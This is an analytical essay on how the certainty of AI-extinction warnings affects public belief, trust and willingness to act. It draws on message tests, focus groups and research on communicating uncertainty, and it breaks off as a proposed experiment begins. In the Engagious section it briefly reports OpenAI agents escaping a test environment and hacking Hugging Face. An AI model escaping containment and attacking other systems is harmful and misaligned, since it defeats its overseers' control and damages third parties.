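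It may mean little that none of the ten experts raised their estimate. Even if each had the same chance of doing so as the people who knew "a great deal", about 22 percent, there would be about a one in 12 chance that none of them would. They had also classified themselves as experts, and may have known more about the public debate than about the technology.

An earlier, better test of experts had produced a similar result. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI. Readers of the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. One unpersuaded participant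 complained that a warning contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predictions that extended past trends into the future. Experts may be hard to persuade because they know which claims to question and so rely less than newcomers on how convincing the speaker sounds.

The share of the Harvard audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose after the talk, from 17 to 28 percent, and the newcomers gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. It may be, but an hour with a confident speaker could make people feel better informed whether or not the speaker is right. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement had little room to grow and rose from 93 to 96 percent, while strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent.

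The audience was very unlike the general public. They already put the risk at about 50 percent, and they had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Forty people completed only the first of the two surveys. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would fall from 6.4 to about 4.4 points, and it would be lower still if some had left because the talk put them off.

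The result is also hard to interpret because Kestin put objections to Soares on stage, gathered beforehand from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The objections may have held estimates down, or Soares's replies may have made the thesis more persuasive than it would have been unchallenged. The results therefore describe how an interested audience reacted to a debate about a near-categorical claim, which is quite different from how a voter would react to the claim on a poster.

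### Pressure to agree

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers to suit what they think a study is meant to find. At Harvard, the speaker was also a co-author of the study, so participants must have known what it was meant to find. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the problem and note that the anonymous format reduces it but doesn't remove it. Anonymity protects people from embarrassment, but a polite listener may still want to give the speaker a good result.

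Demand effects could have produced the differences between newcomers and experts. People with no settled view have little reason to resist a hint about the expected answer, while people who have followed the debate for years may feel no pressure to give it. The survey can't show whether newcomers were persuaded or just being agreeable.

The Observatory's list of extinction events has a related weakness. People who have just watched a video about AI destroying humanity will naturally think of AI when asked what might cause extinction, even if the video did not convince them. The group also asks this question of Americans who have seen no video, to measure public awareness. The share who name AI without prompting rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025, as Otto reported, and reached 34 percent in a later 2026 survey, according to the Existential Risk Observatory.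 Three years of news about AI added the first 17 points, whereas in Georgiadis's study an average of 40 percent of participants added AI or moved it up their list within minutes. Part of the difference is that the study also counted people who moved AI up their list, but much of it may be that the subject was fresh in participants' minds.

A control group does not remove demand effects. Hoes and Gilardi's participants who read five headlines about catastrophe at the start of the survey could guess that the researchers were interested in catastrophe, while the control group had no such clue. But the headline readers had fewer clues than the Harvard audience, because no speaker was present and there was no earlier answer to compare with. The effects were also small, so unless the headlines would otherwise have made people less worried, demand effects can't have added more than about a quarter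 of a point on the five-point scale.

### Two warnings in the same magazine

Among these studies, the Observatory's April 2023 follow-up comes closest to comparing a more certain warning with a less certain one, though not by design. It included two articles. Yudkowsky's "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down" made the blunt case that later became the book. Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy's "Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever" had a title about likelihood. Both appeared in *Time*, so trust in the outlet should not explain a difference in their effects.

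The Existential Risk Observatory reported that readers of Yudkowsky's article raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by about 11 points on average, the most for any of the seven items. Readers of Barten and Yampolskiy's article raised theirs by about 4 points, which tied for the lowest. But concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after each article.

With only 50 readers in each group, even the 7-point gap in estimates could be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible for percentage answers, the confidence interval around the gap would run from about −1 to 15 points. The articles also differed in far more than certainty, and the one with the milder title had a co-author, Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

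If the pattern is real, anchoring could explain it, since a near-certain claim pulls estimates upwards. Worry may depend more on the catastrophe readers picture, which was much the same in both articles. The blunt warning would then look far more effective than the hedged one in a study that measured only probabilities, but the two would look equally effective if the study measured only concern.

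Yudkowsky's readers also said they had become more likely to vote in a referendum on pausing AI, though not necessarily in favour. The increase was 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the joint largest among the items. Because Yudkowsky demanded a shutdown in his article as well as predicting disaster, the demand may have contributed as much to this increase as his certainty did.

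## How do extinction messages rank against messages about jobs, children and real incidents?

An extinction warning can raise concern and still be a poor choice for a campaign, if an equivalent advertisement about jobs or children would have won more supporters. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations tried to find out which AI dangers would move Americans to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Extinction came last, although Trippenbach and colleagues accept in their write-up that AI could cause it, and so had no obvious motive to make the subject look unpersuasive.

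### Eighteen messages on six themes

In an online survey on 20 and 21 October, 1,063 people compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

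The simplest way to score a MaxDiff test is to count the picks:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

A message picked as best every time it appears scores 1, and one picked as worst every time scores −1. Here each message appeared about 1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,540 times. Suppose, using invented counts, that people picked one of the extinction messages as best 700 times and as worst 1,100 times. Its score would be (700 − 1,100) / 3,540 = −0.11. If every pick were independent, sampling error would be about 0.02 either way. Each person made 30 picks, so the margin could be twice as wide, but a score of −0.11 would still be clearly below zero.

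Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the phrasing. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it did worst "across all demographics", which slightly overstates how uniform their results are.

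An average of only three messages can hide large differences between them. Mental health did badly as a theme mainly because of one message written as a story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. The researchers also varied the tactic, for example by spelling out a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, but they did not set out to vary certainty. Their conclusion is about the average for existential risk as a theme, so even if one extinction message said "will" and another said "could", it would not show which did better.

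### What a last place means

Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to roughly zero. One of the six themes has to come last, even if all of them are persuasive.

MaxDiff records only the differences between messages, so its scores cannot show the effect of any message compared with no message. Suppose a respondent has a 10 percent chance of signing a petition if she reads nothing. A message about jobs would raise that to 30 percent, one about children to 28, one about weapons to 25 and one about extinction to 20. Shown all four, she picks extinction as the worst, although it would double her chance of signing. If her chance without a message were 40 percent instead, all four messages would make her less likely to sign, but she would make the same picks.

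The extinction messages also faced strong competition. When one of them appeared, there was about a 76 percent chance that at least one of the other three messages was about jobs or children. Forced choices like this exaggerate how separate people's worries are. Clearer Thinking, which asked people about 16 concerns about AI, found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers, so people who worry a lot about one danger tend to worry about the others too. Someone who repeatedly picks job messages as best and extinction messages as worst may be more afraid of extinction than a calmer person who does the opposite.

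There is some direct evidence that extinction messages can change people's views despite their low rank. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised perceived risk compared with a control group. In Wilson's pilot study, 14 of the 25 people (56 percent) who read the analogy about an eight-year-old employer said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. However, the group was small, and its members were judging their own change of mind.

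The Seismic test has a similar problem. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they collected people's opinions of the messages. Respondents may be poor judges of what would get them to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore top the ranking because it describes a worry people already have, without giving them a reason to act.

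### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, used a method better suited to the question. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group planned to give randomly chosen people messages about different harms from AI, then measure their intentions and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition. It ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores on its index of willingness to act:

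| Theme | Seismic test, United States, October 2025 | Social Change Lab trial, United Kingdom, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children | Second of six | No separate score given |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

The index appears to set the most effective harm at 100 and score the others relative to it, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure doesn't show how many of the people who read about extinction signed.

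Extinction came last in two tests that used different methods in different countries, so the American result is unlikely to be a quirk of MaxDiff. The results differ on jobs, which the essay calls "surprisingly low" in Britain. This may be partly because the American test had no environmental message. National circumstances may also matter. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), American voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, in which an elite uses new technology to rig the economy further. A warning about jobs fits that view. Or the British trial may have picked up what the American focus groups suggested, that people worry about their jobs without thinking of it as a political cause.

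### Do people avoid the thought of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages do badly: people avoid reminders of death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects. The researchers state them confidently early in the paper, but admit near the end that applying them to AI is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. Their test doesn't provide that evidence, because it measured which messages people preferred and not why, but we can still ask which reason best fits the results.

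The theory that people avoid reminders of death fits these results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in large numbers, did better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to the huge public interest in the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Google searches for "AI suicide" rose far above searches for "AI extinction", and people in the focus groups kept returning to two of the cases. If reminders of death made people turn away, these stories should have repelled them too. A stranger's death may be less threatening than one's own, but that wouldn't explain the result for weapons of mass destruction, which threaten the reader as well.

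The reason Rethink Priorities found most often for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement was that other problems mattered more, which doesn't point to avoidance either. This is weak evidence, because people who push away the thought of death may not know they are doing it and will give another reason. But it does offer a simpler explanation of the ranking. In a MaxDiff question, people have to compare extinction with other dangers, and many of those who rejected the statement had objected to that comparison.

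The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, which is a well-established error. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but someone who extends the first year's growth in a straight line expects only elevenfold growth. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that forecasts of runaway AI progress therefore seem unrealistic to most people. But someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take, and messages about jobs ranked first. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument that events could move too fast for humans to control was one of the three that raised people's estimates most. Also, a warning that gives no date doesn't depend on how fast the listener expects AI to improve.

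Personal relevance is a better explanation, though not in the strict sense of relevance to oneself. The psychological finding behind it is mainly that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. In the Seismic test, people over 65 with adult children were among those most drawn to the messages about jobs, although many of them must have retired. People without children ranked the children's theme second. Both groups were responding to harm that would mostly fall on others. The messages about jobs and children may both describe harm that anyone can picture, whoever suffers it.

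A footnote in the paper supports this reading. Its authors had praised *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for changing opinion, and the footnote answers the objection that nuclear war is also an existential threat. They write that by 1983 everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this account, people can respond to a threat of mass death if something like it has already happened. If so, a serious incident involving AI should make warnings of catastrophe more effective. A research firm happened to be testing such warnings in the summer of 2026 when a serious AI incident came to light.

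### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious held its first round of dial tests on 28 and 29 July 2026 and its second on 13 and 20 August, each with four groups divided by sex and politics. The firm began with the theory that a speaker should first talk about the AI problems people already see, use the trust this earns to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation.

The second step was the weak point in the first round. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and it persuaded liberals more than conservatives. Engagious does not explain the difference, but any audience had an obvious reason to doubt the warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing.

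The story that replaced these warnings in August told how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident and many were horrified. What had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real to them. The finished script ran through four stages:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
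2. The incident, as a sign of problems that are beginning to emerge.
3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific rules, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch".

Catastrophe appears in this script only after two stages of preparation, and AI acting alone is the last danger mentioned. By then the audience has heard about lonely children and data centres that use a lot of electricity. The tests therefore don't measure how well an extinction warning would work as the opening line of an advertisement.

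Participants' support for the rules did not depend on fear of catastrophe, but they had reservations. Conservatives still distrusted bureaucracy and liked particular rules much better than the idea of "more regulation". Liberals liked the rules too, but some expected companies to break them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. For campaigners who want testing and incident reports, these doubts may be a bigger obstacle than disbelief in the risk of extinction.

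### Why the two rounds are not a controlled comparison

Engagious gives no figures for how much better the second script did, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the story. Removing the executives could have helped by itself, since they were unpopular with conservatives as a source. To separate the effects of the two changes, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to scripts with the executives, the incident, both or neither.

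At the same time, the firm replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Participants had rejected the earlier claim because they used AI and did not feel any dumber. In the new script, the firm also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made the audience more receptive to what followed.

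Differences in participants and news between rounds could also explain some of the improvement. If each round had 40 participants (an invented but plausible number for four focus groups), a 20-point rise in the share who found catastrophe plausible would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The uncertainty is even larger in focus groups, because one horrified participant can influence the others.

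*UK Compass* describes a British survey in which respondents used real-time dials to rate five policy messages about AI. The strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. The Engagious story has some of these features, since it involves an identifiable company and something that went wrong. It may have appealed to people partly because it gave them someone to hold responsible.

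### What an incident adds to a warning

Even without a controlled test, there is a good reason to expect an incident to persuade people better than an executive does. Evidence should change someone's mind only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI will escape human control with catastrophic results at 5 percent. If she thinks that executives would issue the same warnings either way, because warnings attract investors, then hearing one should leave her at 5 percent. Suppose she also thinks that an incident like the one in the script is three times as likely if the danger is real. Her new estimate is

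(0.05 × 3) / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percent. All the numbers are invented, but they show how an event can count for more than the word of a famous expert.

People may also react more strongly than the evidence justifies. Trippenbach and colleagues expect stories of actual harm to be effective however rare the harm is, because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An escaped AI model is a vivid example, but it shows only that a system can break out and attack computers. A speaker who uses it to warn of human extinction still needs an argument for the remaining steps, and Engagious did not report whether participants noticed the gap.

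The story also reminded participants of films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Engagious thinks this gave them a familiar reference point, while Trippenbach and colleagues fear that films make an AI takeover seem as unreal as superhero villains. Both may be right. A comparison with *Terminator* makes a warning easy to laugh off when people know of no real case, but after they hear of a real escape, the same film may help them imagine what could come next.

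Citing a real incident also lets campaigners avoid part of the dispute about certainty. They can state with full confidence that an AI system escaped and hacked another company, because it happened, and still say only that worse "could" follow. If the incident does most to persuade listeners, the choice between "will" and "could" may matter less than it would in a warning that only makes a prediction.

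Events in September 2026 are consistent with this. Fortune (2026) counted Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, yet news of it spread much further than news of the others. Fortune suggested that the incident had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue. It also mentioned worries about data centres and jobs, and Coxon's air of authority. With only one viral post and several possible causes, nobody can say which cause mattered most.

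### The case for stating extinction openly

Some campaigners conclude from the same rankings that the public needs to hear more about extinction. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that online video creators could help to close it. A low score in October 2025 may partly reflect how few people had come across the argument. Axios reported that millions had by September 2026, so the ranking could be different today. But people who have heard the argument and rejected it may rank it even lower.

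A stronger reply is that a campaign about jobs and children might win only policies that would not stop anyone building superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about these issues will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this to the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. But they acknowledge that progress could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. Voters angry about lost jobs might also be satisfied with retraining schemes.

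In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares supports the complaint about watered-down bills by citing politicians' remarks. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance said that it would protect established technology companies from competitors. Soares took such remarks as a sign that the case for SB 1047 had not got through, while others thought a more watered-down bill might have passed. Opponents of regulation would probably have said the same things about any bill, however frank, so the remarks don't settle which reading is right.

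Choosing warnings by their test scores can look cynical too. Andrew Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* attacks organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. Ng, a computer scientist who wants faster AI development, strongly disagrees that AI will cause extinction but respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear it. If opponents can show that a group talks about water use because water tested well, the group may lose credibility, and a message test would not measure that loss. This is less of a problem for campaigners who really worry about jobs and children as well as extinction.

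Talking openly about extinction can also put off potential supporters. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* commented that they would never join a movement solely about extinction, because they think the arguments are wrong and help AI companies with their marketing, but that they would join one about harms that are already visible. The essay objects to leading with catastrophe when the audience is the general public. It doesn't ask campaigners to drop the subject altogether, and it credits ControlAI with using it to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

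How much campaigners need the extinction argument depends on the policy they want. People in the Engagious groups backed incident reports and a kill switch without it. None of the six measures was a pause or a ban on superintelligence, and in Roniger's experiment the most frightening article had its strongest effect on views about a pause. A message about jobs can win support for safety tests, but it gives people little reason to forbid a technology that might also cure diseases. Campaigners who want a ban will eventually have to explain that they think superintelligence could kill everyone.

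## Does admitting uncertainty cost credibility on other subjects?

Nobody has measured how admitting uncertainty affects the credibility of campaigners who warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, but researchers have measured the effect for messages about sea levels, unemployment, vaccines and other subjects. In most of these experiments, giving a numerical range did little or no harm to trust. Vague hedges and reports of expert disagreement did more harm, though it was usually small.

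A numerical range, such as "between 5% and 22%", gives the audience limits on the error, which a verbal hedge, such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower", does not. A speaker can also express uncertainty by reporting that some experts disagree, or by conceding that nobody can know some of the effects.

### Ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough comparison between numerical ranges and verbal hedges. It covers four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read an official figure for unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that there was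 some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Both the verbal hedge and the range made people think the number was less certain, but only the hedge significantly reduced trust. Across the four online experiments, the hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and the range lowered it by 0.15. If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the plain number would trust it more than a random reader of the hedged number would about 65 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. For the range, this would happen about 54 percent of the time.

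Trust in the people behind the number fell less. The verbal hedge lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations, and the range hardly changed it. Trust in the people should matter more to campaigners than trust in the number. Listeners who become less sure of a number after hearing that it is uncertain have understood the message, but if they decide that the speaker is incompetent, they may ignore the next message too.

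The difference may be partly because people dislike risks they cannot measure. Readers who saw the range could tell that the unemployment figure was off by about 5 percent at most, while those who saw the verbal hedge had to guess. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment, changing "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot" made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range sounds precise, which keeps the admission from looking like incompetence, but they did not test this.

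Adding "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make readers less sure of it. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment saw the rate given as 3.9 percent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as that estimate with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did.

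A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results. In both of its studies, admitting uncertainty without numbers lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did, but it lowered trust in the source in only one study.

Most of these messages were neutral statistics about the past or present. *Should We or Should We Not Include Confidence Intervals in COVID-19 Death* describes an experiment with something closer to a warning, a projection of total deaths from the pandemic. Some people saw the projection with a confidence interval drawn around it, and others saw it without one. The interval did not change how reliable they thought the projection was or how strongly they supported preventive measures.

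### Best cases, worst cases and the unknowable

Giving a range for a prediction can even increase trust. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes an experiment by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues on a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Everyone read a scientific prediction of sea level rise over the next century. One version gave only the most likely rise, about 4 feet. Another added a worst case of 7 feet, and a third added both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

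The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher when a message gave the best and worst cases along with the estimate than when it gave the estimate alone. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust, perhaps because the speaker then seems to be exaggerating. Most extinction warnings mention only the worst case.

Half of the participants also read that storm surge could make the effects of rising seas "worse in unpredictable ways". Stanford News reports that high trust was 4.9 points lower among people who read both the range and this sentence than among people who read only the single estimate. That drop may be due to chance. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) lists the range's benefit as statistically significant, but not the effect of the range combined with the storm-surge sentence.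 It is safer to conclude that the admission cancelled the range's benefit than that it made people trust scientists less than the single estimate did.

The researchers' explanation is that people accept uncertainty with limits, because they expect any forecast to have some, but lose confidence when they hear that the full damage cannot be predicted. But the storm-surge sentence also introduced a second danger and said that things could get worse, so some readers may have reacted to the escalation.

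### When experts disagree

Of the ways to admit uncertainty, reporting expert disagreement has the worst record. In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) showed 2,247 Americans a mock news article about harm to farm workers from climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food or vibrating machinery. One version reported the finding without qualification. The others added a range of 5 to 22 percent, said that much was still unknown, said that future research might change the finding, or said that some experts disagreed.

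In the climate article, the disagreement hedge lowered belief in the claim by 0.20 standard deviations and the scientists' credibility by 0.25, compared with the unqualified version. In the machinery article, it made the scientists less credible than the other hedges did. In the food-labelling article, no wording made a reliable difference. The other three hedges had no reliable effect on any topic, but with only about 150 readers per version, the experiment could have missed small effects. No hedge clearly changed people's willingness to help the workers.

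The 2020 review covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It lists 17 publications in which disagreement among scientists had a negative effect, far more than for any other kind of uncertainty. But in five of the 17, the only negative effect was that readers thought scientists were less certain, which mostly shows that they understood an article about a scientific dispute. At most 12 of the publications, then, are evidence that disagreement damages credibility or belief.

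The review also states that disagreement never had a positive effect and that ranges never had a negative one, but its table contains an exception to each claim. In a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, ranges raised trust but lowered perceived expertise.

Expert disagreement should do more harm than a range, because a range of 1 to 7 feet leaves intact the claim that seas will rise, while a dissenting expert is evidence against it. Gustafson and Rice also suggest that people form something like an average of expert opinion, which each dissenter lowers, and that they prefer vague information to conflicting information.

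In one of the reviewed experiments, researchers told people that 60, 80 or 98 percent of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher percentages increased support for the policy among people who already trusted scientists but reduced it among those who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion to them.

### How prior beliefs change the effect

Opposite reactions can average out to an effect near zero. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what they believed about a subject, then gave them evidence that either fitted or contradicted that belief. In the first study, the researchers told 601 people either that COVID-19 vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they were not. In the second, they told 1,001 people either that hurricanes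 in the United States had become more frequent since 1900 or that they had not. Some participants in both studies also read a verbal statement explaining why the evidence was uncertain.

People whose beliefs fitted the evidence trusted it less when the message admitted uncertainty. People whose beliefs clashed with it trusted it more. For the hurricane study, the researchers' statistical model gives roughly these two lines, with trust and fit both measured in standard deviations from the average:

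trust without the admission = 0.50 × fit

trust with the admission = 0.02 + 0.10 × fit

Uncertainty made trust depend much less on prior beliefs. It lowered trust from 0.50 to 0.12 for someone whose beliefs fit the evidence one standard deviation better than average, and raised it from −0.50 to −0.08 for someone one standard deviation below average. The pattern held whether the evidence showed an increase in hurricanes or no increase.

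Dries and colleagues think a hedge makes unwelcome evidence seem closer to what people already believe. When they asked participants how consistent the information was with their beliefs, the answers followed the same pattern. Van der Bles's team had found no such reversal with immigration statistics. People for and against immigration reacted to uncertainty the same way, and Dries's team suggests this was because the messages were not controversial enough.

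When the message reported an increase in hurricanes, admitting uncertainty made people less likely to believe in the increase, whatever they had believed before. The sceptics trusted the hedged version more but were less persuaded by it, so a campaigner who measured only credibility would have judged the hedge a success with them.

### When later evidence contradicts the speaker

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, measured trust twice, whereas most experiments measure it only once, straight after the message. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. In the certain version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60 percent effective and would significantly reduce infections. In the uncertain version, the representative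 said that it was 50 to 70 percent effective, that there might be things "we don't know yet", and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants were then told that, according to the best research, the vaccine was nearer 40 percent effective.

The two announcements at first produced equal trust and equal willingness to be vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the certain version, ending 0.34 standard deviations lower than in the other group. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, although the final difference was not statistically significant.

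Forty percent lies outside the range of 50 to 70, so both representatives were wrong. The one who expressed uncertainty still lost less trust, perhaps because listeners had been warned that the data were incomplete. That announcement combined a range, an admission of ignorance and softer verbs, so the experiment can't show which of these limited the loss of trust.

Earlier research on this question is mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which people judged earlier forecasts after learning that a terrorist attack had happened. The participants found forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less to blame. In a study of geological forecasts, certain and uncertain forecasters lost similar amounts of credibility after an unlikely event. In a study of an imaginary new pandemic, a very vague announcement about a vaccine ("we are not sure exactly how effective it will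 be") lowered trust from the start.

### Do certain messages spread further?

Hedging may also limit how many people a warning reaches. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score the certainty of about 2.2 million Twitter posts on scientific findings. When someone posted something one standard deviation more uncertain than usual for them, it received about 4 percent fewer retweets. People whose posts were generally more uncertain by the same measure received about 10 percent fewer.

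These are correlations, and firmer findings may also be more interesting, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to write a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten posts and showed them to 292 people. Participants were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the uncertain versions and trusted them 0.39 standard deviations less.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing "will" with "could", and the certain wording did better on both measures. One certain post said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" the benefits of a probiotic, while its hedged counterpart said that the probiotic "might potentially" help. There was no neutral version, so either the overstatement or the double hedge could explain the gap. Readers also had little reason to doubt a strong claim about a probiotic, but they have more reason to doubt a claim that everyone will die.

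### What carries over to AI

In most of these experiments, the audience is told that an effect exists, and only its size is uncertain. For example, seas will rise by 1 to 7 feet, or a vaccine works for 50 to 70 percent of people. A 10 percent chance of extinction, by contrast, leaves a 90 percent chance that it does not happen. The closest AI equivalent of the sea-level experiment would be to replace "a 15 percent chance" with Hinton's "10 to 20 percent", and the evidence suggests that this would reduce trust only slightly. The evidence is a much weaker guide to the effect of replacing "AI will kill everyone" with "there is a 15 percent chance that AI kills everyone", because the second statement makes a different claim.

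The certain messages, such as a government representative's statement that a vaccine is 60 percent effective, were also easy to believe. But a flat prediction that AI will cause human extinction contradicts what most people think, since only 27 percent of voters in The Argument's poll thought that outcome was likely. If the pattern Dries's team found holds for AI, hedging would raise trust among people who doubt the prediction and lower it among those who already expect extinction. The same study suggests that the doubters might trust the speaker more without becoming more worried.

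The wide disagreement among AI experts is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to AI. A range of 1 to 7 feet rules out both no rise and a 50-foot rise. An honest range for the chance of AI catastrophe would have to run from Yann LeCun's near zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent, which would rule out almost nothing. Listeners would probably hear it as an admission that experts disagree or that nobody knows, and those kinds of uncertainty have done worse in studies. A campaigner can avoid this by quoting one expert's narrower range, but listeners may soon hear from another expert who rejects it. The vaccine experiment suggests that a speaker who had claimed certainty would then lose more trust than one who had hedged.

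Disagreement might also work differently for AI. In the climate article, readers had reason to assume that scientists agreed, so a mention of dissent gave them a reason to doubt the claim. People who already know that AI experts are divided would learn less from hearing about dissent. If people do average expert opinions, hearing 99 percent from one expert and zero from another would leave them near 50 percent, far above the median public estimate of about 15 percent that Rethink Priorities found in 2023. Nobody appears to have tested this, though the counterarguments in the AI Impacts polls seemed to lower estimates.

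Admitting ignorance may also mean something different in a warning about AI. The storm-surge sentence was added to a forecast that was complete without it, whereas the claim that nobody can predict or control a superintelligence is part of the argument that it is dangerous. The admission could lower trust in the speaker and still increase fear of the machine, much as Roniger's fearful article was less credible but more alarming.

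The speakers differ too. BBC readers rated the statisticians behind the unemployment figure 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness on average, so the statisticians could lose some trust and still be trusted. Many AI warnings come from campaigners or from executives whose motives the audience already questions. A hedge from them might sound unusually honest, or like an excuse for continuing their work.

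Replacing "could" with a number may protect a campaigner's credibility, but a low number can also anchor listeners who had feared something worse.

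## How would an experiment isolate the effect of certainty?

Changing only the stated likelihood of the catastrophe is hard because readers can draw several conclusions from one changed word. The researcher therefore has to check what they understood. The effect is probably small, so the experiment needs thousands of participants.

### Four matched texts

Suppose the researcher attributes every text to an invented computer scientist, Dr Karen Hill. The certain message reads:

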